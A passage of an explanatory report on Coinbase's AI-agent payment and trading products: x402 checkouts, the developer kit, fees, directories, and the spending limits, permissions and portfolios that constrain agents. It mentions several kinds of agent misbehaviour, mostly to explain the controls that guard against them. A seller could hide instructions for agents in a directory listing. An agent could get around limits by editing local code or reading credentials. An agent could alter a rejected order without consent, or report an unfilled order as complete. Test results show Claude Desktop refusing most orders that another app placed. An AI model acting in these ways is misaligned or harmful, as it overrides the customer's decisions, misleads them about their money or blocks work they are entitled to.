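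A merchant may lose money on a full refund because of the fee. In the example above, the merchant received $98.75 from a $100 sale, so if it refunds $100 and Coinbase keeps the fee, it loses $1.25. Coinbase's refund reference does not mention returning the fee, so a merchant that expects many refunds should find out whether Coinbase returns it before setting prices.

Coinbase gives merchants a way to correct their mistakes, but buyers have no command for requesting a refund and, as Coinbase advertises, no chargeback to force one. An agent that receives the wrong file has to contact the merchant some other way.

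### Testing the announcement against the documentation

Coelho-Prabhu told The Block that selling to agents takes no extra work, and The Paypers reported that merchants needed no additional setup. Some accounts may still have lacked agent payments in August, but by late November Coinbase wrote that each checkout had an `x402_url`. The technical reference still did not list the field as required, so a merchant should create a checkout and confirm that it has the field before promising customers that agents can pay.

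Coinbase's guides describe the `x402_url` only for checkouts created through the API. A shop whose software already creates checkouts this way has little to add, but one that sends payment links by hand would need some software of its own.

Coinbase has a sandbox, a practice version of its system that uses no real money, but as of late November its checkouts had no `x402_url`. Coinbase tells merchants to test with a small real payment instead. This is cheap, since the minimum payment is one cent, but it is awkward for a company that wants to run hundreds of automated tests or see how its software handles a failed capture.

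In December 2025, Coinbase offered Business accounts only in the United States and Singapore, and FinCobra reported the same two countries in August 2026. "All business customers" therefore excludes merchants based elsewhere, but the agent needs only a suitable wallet and USDC.

Coinbase said in its August 11 blog post, quoted by PYMNTS, that funds "settle instantly in USDC". Settlement takes a few seconds, which is close enough to instant for a business used to waiting days for a bank transfer. But programmers have to allow for the delay, because an agent that requests its file immediately after paying will usually get an HTTP 202 (Accepted) response instead.

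In November, agents could still pay only on Base, so the claim about other blockchains remained untrue for them. Since October 26, people have been able to pay with USDC from Ethereum, Base, Polygon, Optimism, Arbitrum or Solana. Coinbase says it will add more networks to the checkout API but has not given a date.

An agent's software can also prevent payment. Software that supports only the exact scheme cannot pay a checkout, even from a wallet with plenty of USDC on Base. In August, Coinbase's sample code added the needed scheme, auth-capture, by hand. By late November, Coinbase's own client included it by default, but agents that use other software may still need to have it added. Some wallets are smart contracts, and in August Coinbase required their owners to set them up on the blockchain before paying, using a little ETH, the currency Base charges for gas.

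Coinbase's other July product for sellers makes the mismatch easy to miss. Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* lists exact, upto and batch-settlement for the SDK's simplified seller settings, but not auth-capture. An agent could therefore pay a seller that uses the SDK but fail to pay a Coinbase Business merchant. The merchant can't fix this because the missing code belongs in the buyer's software.

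## The developer kit and what it costs to use

The CDP x402 SDK lets a business take agent payments on its own server instead of through a Coinbase Business checkout. It is a set of x402 functions that Coinbase added to the CDP SDK, its existing package for building with its wallets. Coinbase had documented them by mid-July 2026, about a week before the announcement.

### What it adds to the open packages

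The x402 project publishes free packages that handle the protocol. A programmer who uses only those has to supply a wallet, choose a facilitator and specify which payment schemes to accept. Coinbase's *x402 in the CDP SDK* describes ready-made versions of all three, along with spending limits.

The wallet saves the programmer the most trouble. In x402's own sample code, the buyer's program reads the wallet's secret key from its settings, so anyone who gets into those settings can empty the wallet. With the SDK, Coinbase creates the wallet and signs payments when the program sends a request. The program identifies itself with an API key (a password for software) and a second credential called a wallet secret, so the programmer still has secrets to protect. Payments also require Coinbase's signing service to be available.

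The SDK also connects a seller's server to Coinbase's facilitator and prepares each paid service for the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory. A program that doesn't communicate over the web, such as one that reads jobs from a message queue, can have a Coinbase wallet sign an x402 payment directly.

Coinbase built all this on the open packages, so a seller that already runs an x402 server can adopt Coinbase's facilitator by changing one line. Switching to a competitor later should be about as easy.

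People who don't want to write payment code can use Agentic Wallet. It comes with skills, which are instructions that an AI agent can install and follow. According to Base's *x402 payments*, these skills work in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent can use one skill to pay for services and another to set up its own paid service.

### The code for seller and buyer

Suppose the weather company from the first section stops using checkouts and sells its 50-cent files through the SDK. Its website runs on Express, a common tool for building web servers. After two lines that load the necessary functions, the company adds this:

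```typescript
const server = await createX402Server({
  routes: { "GET /rainfall": { price: "$0.50" } },
});
app.use(paymentMiddlewareFromHTTPServer(server));
```

`"GET /rainfall"` is a route, meaning a type of request and an address on the company's site. `createX402Server` sets up a wallet to receive the money, connects to the facilitator and prepares the payment terms. The last line installs middleware, code that handles each request before the company's own code. The middleware lets people open pages without a price for free, but when someone requests the rainfall file, it replies with a 402 and then has the facilitator verify and settle the payment.

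The buyer's program needs three lines after its own two for loading functions:

```typescript
const client = new CdpX402Client();
const fetchAndPay = wrapFetchWithPayment(fetch, client);
const file = await fetchAndPay("https://weather.example/rainfall");
```

`fetch` is the ordinary JavaScript command for requesting a web address. The wrapped version works the same way unless a server replies with a 402, in which case it has the client sign a payment and then sends the request again.

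In Coinbase's *Quickstart* for buyers, the first run fails because the new wallet is empty. The program prints the wallet's address, and the programmer sends USDC there. Coinbase gives out free test USDC for practice on a test version of Base.

Agents can also pay the weather company's new server more easily than its old one. The new server puts the payment terms in the standard header of its 402 reply, so ordinary x402 software can pay without the extra code that the checkout version required.

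### Three lines of code, and everything else

The Paypers reported Coinbase's claim that a developer could add x402 payments to an API, an MCP server or a web service with three lines of code. The seller's code above has two statements, plus two that load the functions, so the claim fairly describes what a programmer types into an existing Express site. The claim leaves out the setup, which the table lists as of August 2026.

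| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase credentials | API key and wallet secret | API key and wallet secret |
| Wallet | One to receive payments | One with USDC in it |
| Software | Node.js 22 or later and seven packages, including Express | Node.js 22 or later and six packages |
| Before real payments | A public web address and a switch from test networks to real ones | A spending cap, since the client otherwise signs for whatever the server asks |

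By November, Coinbase had changed its seller's guide so that sellers supply their own receiving address, which can belong to a Coinbase Business account. They no longer need a wallet secret, but they have to supply a second address if they also want payments on Solana.

A useful service usually needs more code as well. If the analyst's agent must name a county, the company should describe the request format and give an example. Otherwise, Coinbase warns, agents could find the service but fail to call it correctly.

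The claim also depended on the programming language. In mid-July the SDK's x402 functions worked only in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. By August Coinbase had added a Python function for connecting to its facilitator, but the SDK still had no Python version of `createX402Server` or `CdpX402Client`. In Coinbase's *Quickstart* for sellers, the complete sample server takes about 20 lines in TypeScript and about 40 in Python. The open x402 packages support TypeScript, Python and Go.

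Coinbase publishes a skill for each quickstart that lets an AI coding agent carry out the steps in the programmer's own project. The number of lines of code then matters less than the account, credentials and money, which the programmer still has to provide.

### The facilitator's fee on 100,000 calls

Coinbase began charging for its facilitator on January 1, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). As of August, the first 1,000 on-chain transactions each month are free and each one after that costs $0.001, according to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*. Verification is always free.

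Consider a company that sells 100,000 stock quotes a month. Under the exact scheme, each sale is one on-chain transaction, so Coinbase charges for 99,000 of them:

99,000 × $0.001 = $99

If a quote costs $0.001, the company takes in $100 and keeps $1 after the $99 fee. At $0.01 a quote, it takes in $1,000, and the fee is 9.9% of that. At the weather company's price of 50 cents, the fee would be about 0.2% of revenue.

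Since December 2025, the facilitator has also rejected payments below $0.001. That minimum equals its fee, so a seller charging $0.001 earns nothing from exact payments after the first 1,000. In its selling skill for Agentic Wallet, Coinbase suggests charging $0.001 to $0.01 for a simple data lookup.

Coinbase's *FAQ* adds that gas is a separate cost. The facilitator pays it, and Coinbase's price table contains no charge to sellers for it.

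Batch-settlement can remove most of the fee, because the facilitator checks the buyers' vouchers for free and the seller collects on many of them in one transaction. The saving depends on how many calls each deposit covers and how often the seller collects. The table assumes that 100 buyers each make 1,000 calls at $0.001 in a 30-day month and use up their deposits. A claim records what the seller is owed, and a settlement sends the money to the seller's wallet.

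| Setup | On-chain transactions | Monthly fee | Share of $100 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100,000 | $99.00 | 99% |
| Batch: each deposit covers 5 calls, hourly claims, daily settlement | 20,750 | $19.75 | 20% |
| Batch: each deposit covers 1,000 calls, hourly claims, daily settlement | 850 | $0 | 0% |
| Batch: each deposit covers 1,000 calls, claims every minute, settlement every 5 minutes | Up to 51,940 | Up to $50.94 | Up to 51% |

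x402's software for buyers defaults to five calls per deposit, and the timing in the last row comes from x402's sample code for sellers. A seller that copies the sample code unchanged could therefore still lose half its revenue to fees. The seller can fix the timing, but the buyer's software sets the size of each deposit. Each deposit counts as a transaction on the seller's bill, and so does refunding an unused one.

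Sellers who use batch-settlement also can't use the short version of the code. Coinbase's *Production Configuration* tells them to set up the scheme themselves with the open packages' longer route settings. They must also store the vouchers and run a program that collects on them. The sample code in Base's *Batch high frequency payments* requires another secret key to sign claims and refunds, so the seller again has to store a key. A seller can leave this signing to the facilitator, but then must close out its buyers' old deposits before changing facilitators.

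### What the buyer pays to sign

According to Coinbase's *Pricing*, the company also charges $0.005 per wallet operation after the first 5,000 each month, and signing a payment counts as one operation. AWS Marketplace's *Coinbase Wallets for AgentCore Payments* lists the same price for Coinbase wallets in Amazon's service for running AI agents.

If a single buyer made all 100,000 calls from a Coinbase-managed wallet, it would pay for 95,000 signatures:

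95,000 × $0.005 = $475

That is almost five times the seller's fee, for purchases that total $100 at $0.001 each. Even at $0.01 a call, signing would add 47.5% to the price. The 100 buyers in the previous example would pay nothing for signing if each had its own Coinbase developer account, because each buyer's 1,000 signatures would fit within the free allowance. The charge therefore falls on heavy users, such as a company that runs many agents from one account.

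Batch-settlement doesn't solve this by itself, because the buyer signs a voucher for every call. x402's software can assign the vouchers to a separate key, and if the buyer stored that key itself, Coinbase would have nothing to bill for. But the buyer would then lose the SDK's main convenience, which is not having to store keys. For frequent purchases worth a fraction of a cent, the open packages with a self-managed wallet are cheaper.

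### How the Bazaar and Agentic.Market list a service

The Bazaar directory had more than 23,000 entries in August 2026, according to Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)*. The TypeScript SDK attaches a short description of each route to the route's payment terms, and the facilitator adds the route to the directory after settling a payment for it, so sellers don't fill in a form to join. By November, Coinbase said adding a route could take up to 15 minutes.

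Before going live, a seller can have Coinbase check that the service responds correctly and that its description is in the right format. Coinbase's checklist then tells the seller to complete a paid call, which the seller's own test agent can make. An entry therefore shows that one payment went through, but not that anyone else wanted the service. Coinbase removes entries that go 30 days without a payment.

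The Bazaar ranks services by how many buyers they have, how much they sell and how recently, and updates these figures every six hours. The ranking also depends on the quality of each service's description. Coinbase limits descriptions to 500 characters, and its facilitator does not verify or settle payments for a service that exceeds the limit.

Agents also read the description when deciding what to buy, so a dishonest seller could hide instructions in it. As of November, Coinbase's *Configure discovery with the CDP SDK* bars any text that could instruct an agent instead of describing the service. Coinbase screens each service before listing it and again later. The section on security flaws covers manipulation of the directory.

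In TypeScript, paid routes are listed in the Bazaar by default. To keep one out, a seller has to build the server from the open packages instead of calling `createX402Server`. In Python, a service stays unlisted unless the seller adds a description.

An agent can search the Bazaar through MCP, and software can query it over the web. Coinbase requires no API key for searches. The analyst's agent might search for historical rainfall by county and receive a list of matching services. It can then request a file from one and pay when it receives the 402 response.

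People can browse the same services on Agentic.Market, a public website that opened on April 20, 2026. According to *Introducing Agentic.Market* (Prince and Organ, 2026), the site shows each service's prices, total calls, number of different payers and last activity. The payer count is the most useful of these to a buyer because it helps distinguish a service with real customers from one that has only paid itself.

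A buyer whose wallet comes from the CDP SDK needs an API key from Coinbase. Prince's promise of access "with zero API keys required," which Stephanie reports in *Coinbase's x402 launches Agentic.market to expand AI agent payments*, applies to the services, which accept a payment in place of an account.

Prince and Organ also want the site to be a neutral hub for everything that accepts x402, but so far it depends heavily on Coinbase. A service enters the directory only when Coinbase's facilitator processes a payment for it, so a seller that uses another facilitator has to send at least one payment through Coinbase's to appear. At launch, the site had 70 curated services, which rank above the rest. Coinbase requires candidates to be available at least 99% of the time over 30 days, then uses its own judgment to choose among those that qualify.

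### Choosing between the SDK and a checkout

The table compares an agent's purchase through each product. SDK network support is as of August 2026, and checkout details are as of November.

| | CDP x402 SDK | Coinbase Business checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the payment | Coinbase's facilitator, at the request of the seller's server | Coinbase, at a web address it hosts |
| Who holds the money | Nobody between buyer and seller under exact; an escrow contract under batch-settlement | An escrow, then Coinbase in the merchant's account |
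| Payment schemes | Exact, upto and batch-settlement | Auth-capture |
| Blockchains | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, World and Solana | Base |
| Currency | USDC by default, with other tokens possible | USDC |
| Lowest price | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| Coinbase's fee | $0.001 per on-chain transaction after 1,000 a month | A rate shown in the merchant's account |
| Refunds | The seller sends a new payment | The merchant uses Coinbase's refund command |

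Not every scheme works on every blockchain. The Solana support described earlier covered only `exact`, but by late November Coinbase's changelog also listed `upto` on Solana.

A seller's location may determine whether it uses the SDK or a checkout. Coinbase said in November 2025 that its facilitator was available in more than 100 countries, so the SDK is open to many sellers who can't get a Coinbase Business account. The SDK also works on test networks, while agent payments to a checkout don't. A shop that sells mainly to people gains more from a checkout and its payment page.

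If the 1% checkout fee that FinCobra reported for some merchants applies, a seller that could use either product and has used its free transactions would pay less through the SDK on sales above 10 cents and less through the checkout on sales below that. On each 50-cent file, the weather company would pay half a cent through a checkout and a tenth of a cent through the SDK. On a one-cent report, the checkout fee would be only a hundredth of a cent, so the checkout would be cheaper unless Coinbase rounds its fee up.

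Refunds are easier through a checkout because Coinbase tracks them. With exact or upto, the seller has to find the buyer's wallet address, send the money and keep its own record. A transfer from a Coinbase-managed wallet counts as two wallet operations, which together cost one cent after the free allowance, so the fee for refunding a one-cent report could equal the report's price.

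## How an agent trades through a Coinbase account

An agent that trades through Coinbase for Agents uses the cash or assets the customer already keeps at Coinbase. The trade itself does not use x402, although the agent can use x402 to buy market data beforehand.

### Two ways to connect

With remote MCP, the customer's AI app communicates with a server that Coinbase runs. The customer signs in on Coinbase's site, so the app never needs their password. They then choose what the agent may do and which portfolios (separate pots of assets within the account) it may use.

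The alternative is the Coinbase CLI, a command-line tool that the customer installs on a computer. The agent runs commands through the tool, which authenticates with an API key the customer created. The CLI also includes an MCP server that runs on the same computer, for agents that use MCP tools instead of commands.

The table follows Coinbase's setup guide as of December 1, 2026.

| | Remote MCP | Coinbase CLI |
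|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Coinbase's server | The customer's computer |
| Credential | Coinbase sign-in | API key |
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Claude, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Grok, Grok Bot, Hermes, Muse, Perplexity Computer and Supertake | Cursor, Windsurf and other coding agents that can run commands |
| Streamed updates through `--watch` | No | Yes |

These lists changed during the year. Coinbase released the CLI on June 12 and the remote connection on June 19. The remote connection at first worked only with Claude and ChatGPT. In its launch post, Coinbase recommended the CLI for Claude Code and Codex, which now connect remotely. In early August, Coinbase invited customers to connect any agent that supports MCP. By December, apps needed Coinbase's approval to use the remote connection, and Coinbase didn't support apps that could use neither that connection nor the CLI.

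ChatGPT users can connect to a Coinbase account through Coinbase's official plugin or a custom connection. The plugin, available to US customers, shows a confirmation card before it places, changes or cancels an order. The custom connection has no such card, but users need it to buy research data or trade international derivatives because the plugin supports neither.

### What an agent could trade in June and December

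| Asset | At launch in June | On December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | Yes | More than 900 trading pairs |
| US futures | "Derivatives" announced | Yes, from the customer's default portfolio only |
| International derivatives | Not listed separately | Yes, for eligible accounts on supported remote connections |
| US stocks | Planned | Eligible stocks |
| Index funds and commodities | Planned | Not listed |
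| Prediction markets | Planned | Still planned |

Coinbase wrote in June that derivatives trading was fully enabled. But its changelog lists US futures for agents as a new release above the July x402 entries, which places the release after them. The June post may have been premature, or it may have referred to other derivatives.

Coinbase added stocks after futures, starting with companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and then added international contracts. It did not list these contracts on November 16, but by December 1 an agent could trade perpetuals, which are futures with no expiry date, and dated futures from the derivatives exchange Deribit.

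Stock trading has more rules than crypto trading, which never closes. An agent can place a market order for a stock only during regular hours. Before the market opens, after it closes and overnight, it has to order whole shares and set a limit price.

### The July additions

The Paypers reported that on July 23 customers got a live list of their agent's orders, with the status, price and size of each. Agents also got market data over WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the exchange can push updates as they happen. Le (2026), in *Coinbase Opens AI Agent Payments to Business Customers*, quotes two of Coinbase's examples of the new conditional instructions, "buy ETH if it dips 5%" and "sell when my order fills".

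Coinbase promoted the stream as the same data that institutional trading desks use, but according to Coinbase's *WebSocket Overview*, the feed is public and most of the market channels work without a login. A second feed carries updates on a customer's own orders. The July release let people use this data by talking to an agent instead of writing a program.

The features a customer can use depend on how they connect. Coinbase's May 30 guide listed no streaming option for the CLI. By December the CLI had one, `--watch`, but Coinbase warned agents that it doesn't work through remote MCP. Someone who connects Claude or ChatGPT by signing in therefore can't use it to follow prices.

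### What watches the price, and what happens if the agent stops

Le quotes Coinbase's July promise that "it watches the market and executes for you". "It" appears to mean the agent. A language model reads some text, responds and stops, so for the agent to watch the market, something else has to track the price or start the model again.

Suppose ETH costs $2,000 and the customer asks the agent to buy if it falls 5%, to $1,900. The agent could carry this out in three ways.

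| Method | What watches the price | If the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Place a limit order at $1,900 now | The exchange | The order stays open and can still fill |
| Follow prices with `--watch`, then place an order | A program on the customer's computer | No order goes out |
| Check the price on a schedule through remote MCP | The agent, each time it runs | No order goes out |

A limit order is an instruction to trade at a stated price or better. Once the exchange has the order, the customer can turn the computer off. In June, Coinbase described an agent setting limit orders for market drops of 5%, 10% and 15%.

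With `--watch`, the computer has to stay on and connected. Scheduled checks avoid this if the AI app runs them on its own servers, but they can miss short movements. If ETH drops to $1,880 at 10:20 and recovers to $1,960 by 11:00, an agent that checks once an hour won't detect a 5% fall. Coinbase advises agents on remote MCP against checking too often. Its starter prompt for that connection is for keeping a portfolio near a target mix, and it lets the customer choose how often the agent checks.

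Coinbase doesn't specify which method an agent will choose for a given instruction, or whether the agent automatically resumes watching the price after an interruption. Judging by its guides, the agent or the customer's computer does the watching unless the agent has already placed an order. Asking for a limit order by name is therefore safer for a customer who needs the purchase to happen.

An instruction like "sell when my order fills" raises the same problem. Coinbase lets a trader attach exits to an order, which sell if the price later reaches a chosen profit or loss, and the exchange can handle those without the agent. But if the customer wants to sell bitcoin as soon as an ETH order fills, the agent has to notice the fill and send a second order.

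An agent that stops running can also leave open orders that the customer no longer wants. Kraken, a rival exchange, offers a command that cancels all open orders if the customer's program stops sending regular signals. Coinbase's May command list had no equivalent, so the customer or a restarted agent had to cancel the orders.

Recurring trades also need something to start the agent each time. Coinbase's June example was buying $20 of ETH every day for two weeks. In its December guide, Coinbase tells agents that connecting an account doesn't authorize recurring trades, and that the customer has to approve a schedule separately. For stocks, the customer should also decide what the agent does on a holiday or when no current price is available.

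### One order from sentence to execution

Suppose a customer writes, "Buy 100 USDC of ETH at the market price in my agent portfolio."

1. The agent finds the right product, ETH-USDC, and checks its price and the portfolio's balance.
2. It asks Coinbase for a preview. Coinbase estimates the price, the fee and the slippage, which is how far the price may move against the customer as the order fills. Nothing has been bought yet.
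3. The customer confirms the order, if the app asks.
4. The agent submits the order with a unique ID. If the connection drops and it tries again with the same ID, Coinbase returns the existing order instead of buying twice.
5. Coinbase checks the agent's permissions and any spending limits, then executes the order through Coinbase Advanced, its service for active traders.
6. The agent looks up the result, including the average price and the fee.

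With the CLI, the preview in step 2 is one command:

```
coinbase orders preview product_id=ETH-USDC side=BUY type=market quote_size=100
```

`quote_size` is the amount to spend. To sell, the agent instead uses `base_size`, the amount of ETH. Changing `preview` to `create` places the order.

The last step matters because Coinbase's reply to a new order contains an order ID, which shows only that the order exists. A market order normally fills at once, but a limit order can wait for days or never fill, so an agent that reports the trade as complete when it receives the ID may be wrong.

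Apps differ most in how orders are confirmed. In the official ChatGPT plugin, the customer approves the order on Coinbase's card. Elsewhere, confirmation depends on the AI app and its settings. In the instructions for the CLI's first version, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *@coinbase/coinbase-cli*, Coinbase suggests letting Claude Code look up prices and balances without asking. It doesn't suggest the same for placing orders, so Claude Code would still ask before a trade unless the customer had changed its settings.

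Coinbase warns that previews may fail for stocks, and it offers none for international derivatives. For US futures, the preview includes the predicted liquidation price, at which Coinbase would close the position because the customer's deposit no longer covered the losses. International contracts carry a similar risk but have no preview to show that price, so Coinbase tells agents to explain that the preview is missing and to get approval for the exact order.

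Trades through an agent cost the same as other trades on Coinbase Advanced. The fee depends on how much the customer has traded in the past 30 days and whether the order is a maker or a taker. A maker order waits until someone accepts it, as the $1,900 limit order would. A taker order fills immediately against a waiting order, as the market order above does. The agent can look up the customer's current rates with `coinbase fees`.

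### How a vague instruction becomes the wrong product

Suppose the customer has 500 USDC and no ordinary dollars, and tells the agent only, "Buy $100 of ETH." Coinbase lists ETH-USD and ETH-USDC as separate products. It warns that an agent may choose ETH-USD by default, in which case the order would fail because the account has no dollars.

If the customer has both dollars and USDC, the order goes through but spends the wrong balance. The customer loses little money, because a USDC is worth about a dollar, but may have been keeping those dollars for a bill.

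Other misunderstandings could cost the customer more. "Get me some bitcoin exposure" might mean buying bitcoin or buying a bitcoin futures contract. Futures orders are sized in contracts, so an agent that reads "buy 2" as two contracts may take on a very different amount of risk from what the customer intended, and someone would have to read the order preview to catch the mistake.

An agent can also go wrong by trying to be helpful. If Coinbase rejects a stock order because the market has closed, the agent could turn it into a limit order for the overnight session. Coinbase tells agents to report the rejection and ask the customer before placing a new order, since the customer didn't agree to the new terms.

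Coinbase advises customers to give the order type, amount, asset and portfolio in one instruction. Its example, "Buy 1 USDC of ETH in my agent portfolio", leaves out the order type. An agent would probably choose a market order, which makes little difference for one dollar but can matter for a large purchase of a thinly traded token.

### Coinbase's tests with Claude and ChatGPT

Coinbase tested whether Claude and ChatGPT would create orders through the remote connection.

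| App | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude on the web | Reliably created orders from clear instructions, after showing a preview and asking for confirmation in the chat |
| ChatGPT on the web | Reliably created orders from clear instructions in one turn, except with GPT-5.5 Pro, which didn't appear to find the Coinbase connection by itself |
| Claude Desktop | Refused most orders that Claude on the web created; Sonnet 4.6 placed them if the customer explicitly authorized the purchase |

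Coinbase also found that less capable models sometimes chose the wrong product, such as ETH-USD instead of ETH-USDC. It recommends that customers using those models require confirmation before each order.

The two versions of Claude gave different results even though both connect to the same Coinbase server, so the app around the model, with its own instructions and safety rules, seems to affect whether an order goes through. A customer who has tested an instruction in one app can't assume it will work in another. Coinbase doesn't explain why Claude Desktop refused.

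Coinbase gives no number of attempts, success rate or test date, and doesn't list all the models or instructions it tried, so the results are hard to use for anything more precise. "Reliably" could mean 99 orders out of 100, in which case an agent placing 20 orders a day would fail on about one order every five days. Coinbase published the same findings on November 16 and December 1, although it had added international derivatives in between. It reports no results for Grok, Perplexity Computer or the CLI.

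These tests also didn't measure whether the agents made good trades. An agent can place exactly the order it was asked to place and still lose money if the idea behind it was bad. Lincoln Murr, who leads Coinbase's AI products, described a personal agent in The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots*. Every week, the agent brings a portfolio back to its target mix, reads the news and may put $10 into something it picks. Murr didn't say how those purchases had performed.

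Rebalancing takes less judgment than choosing an investment from the news. If the target is 60% bitcoin and the current share is 66%, the agent only has to calculate how much to sell. To choose an investment from the news, it has to predict something that other traders, who can read the same news, have not already built into the price.

### Buying data from the curated catalog

An agent can use x402 to buy research from a catalog of providers that Coinbase has selected. On December 1 there were seven:

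- Nansen and Arkham, which track crypto wallets and who is behind them
- Glassnode, which publishes statistics about blockchains
- Massive, which sells stock market data
- Dripstack, which sells market analysis
- Exa and You.com, which search the web

For example, the customer might ask what large ETH investors are doing and let the agent spend 1 USDC on research. The agent searches the catalog for free and finds a suitable report with an approximate price. It then requests the report and states the most it will pay. The provider gives the exact price in its 402 reply. If the price is within both the agent's maximum and Coinbase's cap of 5 USDC per payment, the tool pays and returns the report.

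The agent pays with USDC from the customer's Coinbase account, so the customer doesn't need a separate wallet or a subscription with each provider. However, the 1 USDC budget is only an instruction to the agent, and Coinbase doesn't enforce it across several purchases.

As with trades, the agent has to be careful about retries. It gives each purchase an ID and should reuse that ID if the connection fails, because retrying with a new one could reserve the money twice. A payment can also succeed even if the provider returns nothing useful. Coinbase tells agents to report the payment and the delivery separately, since the customer can't reverse a settled payment.

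Coinbase treats research and trading as separate decisions, so an agent that buys the report with its research budget still needs authorization before it buys ETH.

### Why this account can't pay a Coinbase Business merchant

The catalog is much narrower than what Coinbase described in June, when it said customers would be able to pay for anything from computing to images. The agent's purchasing tool accepts only addresses in the catalog, so it can't buy from the other services in the Bazaar or pay at a merchant's checkout.

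A lower-level command, `pay`, takes a seller's payment terms from the agent and returns a signed payment for the agent to send. It probably won't work with an ordinary shop, because Coinbase's safety rules describe x402 payments from the account as going to curated data providers, with the same 5 USDC cap.

In July, Coinbase therefore announced tools for businesses to sell to agents and for agents to use a Coinbase account, but the two don't connect directly. The agent that Coelho-Prabhu described to The Block pays merchants from its own wallet, which Coinbase for Agents doesn't supply. For x402 payments outside the catalog, Coinbase points customers to a separate product, Wallet MCP.

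To buy the rainfall file before trading on it, the insurance analyst therefore needs a second connection for the agent's wallet and has to fund that wallet with USDC. The agent can't move the money from the Coinbase account because none of its trading tools can withdraw funds. When Coinbase for Agents launched, The Block reported that agents would be able to pay without users having to fund separate wallets. As of December, that was true for payments to the seven data providers, but not to the merchants Coinbase had signed up to sell to agents.

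## What limits an agent's spending and who bears a loss

The insurance analyst's agent can now spend from both the Coinbase account it trades from and the separate wallet it uses to pay merchants. The analyst might tell it to spend no more than $20 from either, but whether it can exceed that limit depends on which software checks the amount.

### Three places to put a limit

| Where the limit is | Example | Can the agent exceed it? |
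|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's servers | The maximum order size in Coinbase for Agents | No, because Coinbase refuses the order |
| The developer's own program | The SDK's payment caps | Only if the agent can change the program or get around it |
| The prompt | "Spend no more than 1 USDC on research" | Yes |

If a spending limit is set only in a prompt, the model has to keep track of the limit, add up what it has spent and stop before exceeding it. The model reads the prompt alongside other text, including web pages written by strangers. If it misreads the instruction or a web page misleads it, nothing else enforces the limit.

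A limit in the developer's program is more dependable because ordinary code does the arithmetic. But that code often runs on the same computer as the agent. An agent that can edit files or read the wallet's credentials could get around the limit, though it can't edit anything on Coinbase's servers.

For this reason, Fireblocks, which supplies wallets to companies, puts no spending cap in its x402 agent. According to its *x402 agent spending controls*, Fireblocks enforces the limits on its side, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer the agent runs on. The agent can then lose no more than the wallet's balance.

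The blockchain enforces some limits too, but only on one payment at a time. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of authorizing a payment on copies of deployed contracts and confirmed that the token contract enforces only the fields the wallet signs. An exact x402 payment has no field for a weekly budget, so an agent with a $20 weekly budget can sign a hundred valid $1 payments.

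### The limits on orders

When Coinbase for Agents launched in June, Coinbase said customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size and control how much an agent could spend. By December 1, 2026, Coinbase had documented two limits in US dollars, which the customer sets on its website:

- The per-order limit is the most that a single order can be worth.
- The rolling limit is the most that all orders in the past 24 hours can be worth together.

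Coinbase checks every new or edited order against both limits, including orders that a customer approves on ChatGPT's confirmation card. If an order would exceed a limit, Coinbase refuses it and reports how much of the limit remains. The agent can look up its limits but can't change them. Setting a limit to 0 pauses all of the agent's orders, but the agent can still cancel existing ones.

The biggest gap is that an agent's spending has no cap unless the customer sets one. A customer can connect an agent by pasting in a single line and never visit the settings page.

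Coinbase also exempts several actions from the limits:

- closing a position
- take-profit and stop-loss exits attached to an order
- conversions
- transfers between the customer's own portfolios

Exempting exits from the limit is sensible, since blocking a stop-loss order could keep the customer in a losing trade. It is riskier to exempt conversions, because an agent could change what the customer holds without using any of the limit.

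An order can also cost more than the limit because Coinbase estimates its value on submission and leaves out fees. If an order for a set quantity of an asset is valued at $99 and the price then rises, it could fill at $101 despite a $100 limit. For a market buy, the agent can avoid this by setting the amount to spend instead of the quantity. If a limit applies and Coinbase can't value an order, it refuses the order.

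Both limits apply to the value of orders, not to how much the customer could lose. A mistaken $100 purchase of ETH leaves the customer with about $100 of ETH. The possible loss on a futures order depends on the size of the contract. Coinbase's guide doesn't explain whether a futures order counts at the contract's full value or at the smaller deposit behind it, so a customer can't tell how much futures risk a $100 limit allows.

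### Permissions, portfolios and withdrawals

Permissions are stricter than spending limits because they can rule out trading. An agent needs read access to look up prices and balances, and write access to place orders or move funds. Coinbase checks these permissions on every request. If the analyst wants only a daily summary of the account, read access is enough, and the agent then can't trade even if it misunderstands an instruction. For the CLI, the API key has separate permissions for trading and for transfers between portfolios.

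An isolated portfolio limits how much money the agent can reach. The customer creates it on Coinbase's website, puts in only what they are willing to risk, and gives the agent access to nothing else. If the isolated portfolio holds $500, the agent can't trade with the $20,000 in the main portfolio, even if the customer forgot to set spending limits. The protection weakens if the agent has access to a second portfolio and permission to make transfers, because transfers don't count toward spending limits.

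As of December, isolated portfolios worked only for spot crypto, meaning the coins themselves, so a customer who wanted an agent to trade US futures had to give it access to the default portfolio.

Coinbase also doesn't give the agent a tool for withdrawing crypto or cash, so someone who takes control of the agent can't simply tell it to send them the money. The only payments it can make are to the selected data providers through x402, capped at 5 USDC each.

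That cap doesn't limit the number of payments. An agent that bought a 5 USDC report every hour would spend 120 USDC a day, and none of it would count toward the order limits. Coinbase takes the money from the customer's retail USDC balance, so a small trading portfolio may not limit this spending either. Coinbase says other account controls "may apply", but doesn't name them.

To end an agent's access, the customer has to revoke its connection in Coinbase's security settings or, if the agent connects through the CLI, delete the API key. Deleting a chat or an installed skill does not end its access.

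According to Coinbase, the customer sets a maximum spend per call and per session for the separate agent wallet used for x402 payments, and the agent can't change either limit. The agent can pay x402 services from this wallet but can't send money to any other address. This restricts the agent less than the catalog of data providers does, because anyone can set up an x402 service.

### A misread instruction, order by order

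Suppose a customer puts 1,000 USDC in an isolated portfolio, sets a $100 order limit and a $300 daily limit, and asks an agent to buy 90 USDC worth of ETH once. The agent runs every hour. It first misreads the amount, then treats the instruction as new on each run.

| Time | Order | Result | Total in past 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Buy 900 USDC of ETH | Refused, over the $100 limit | $0 |
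| 09:01 | Buy 90 USDC of ETH | Placed, as the customer intended | $90 |
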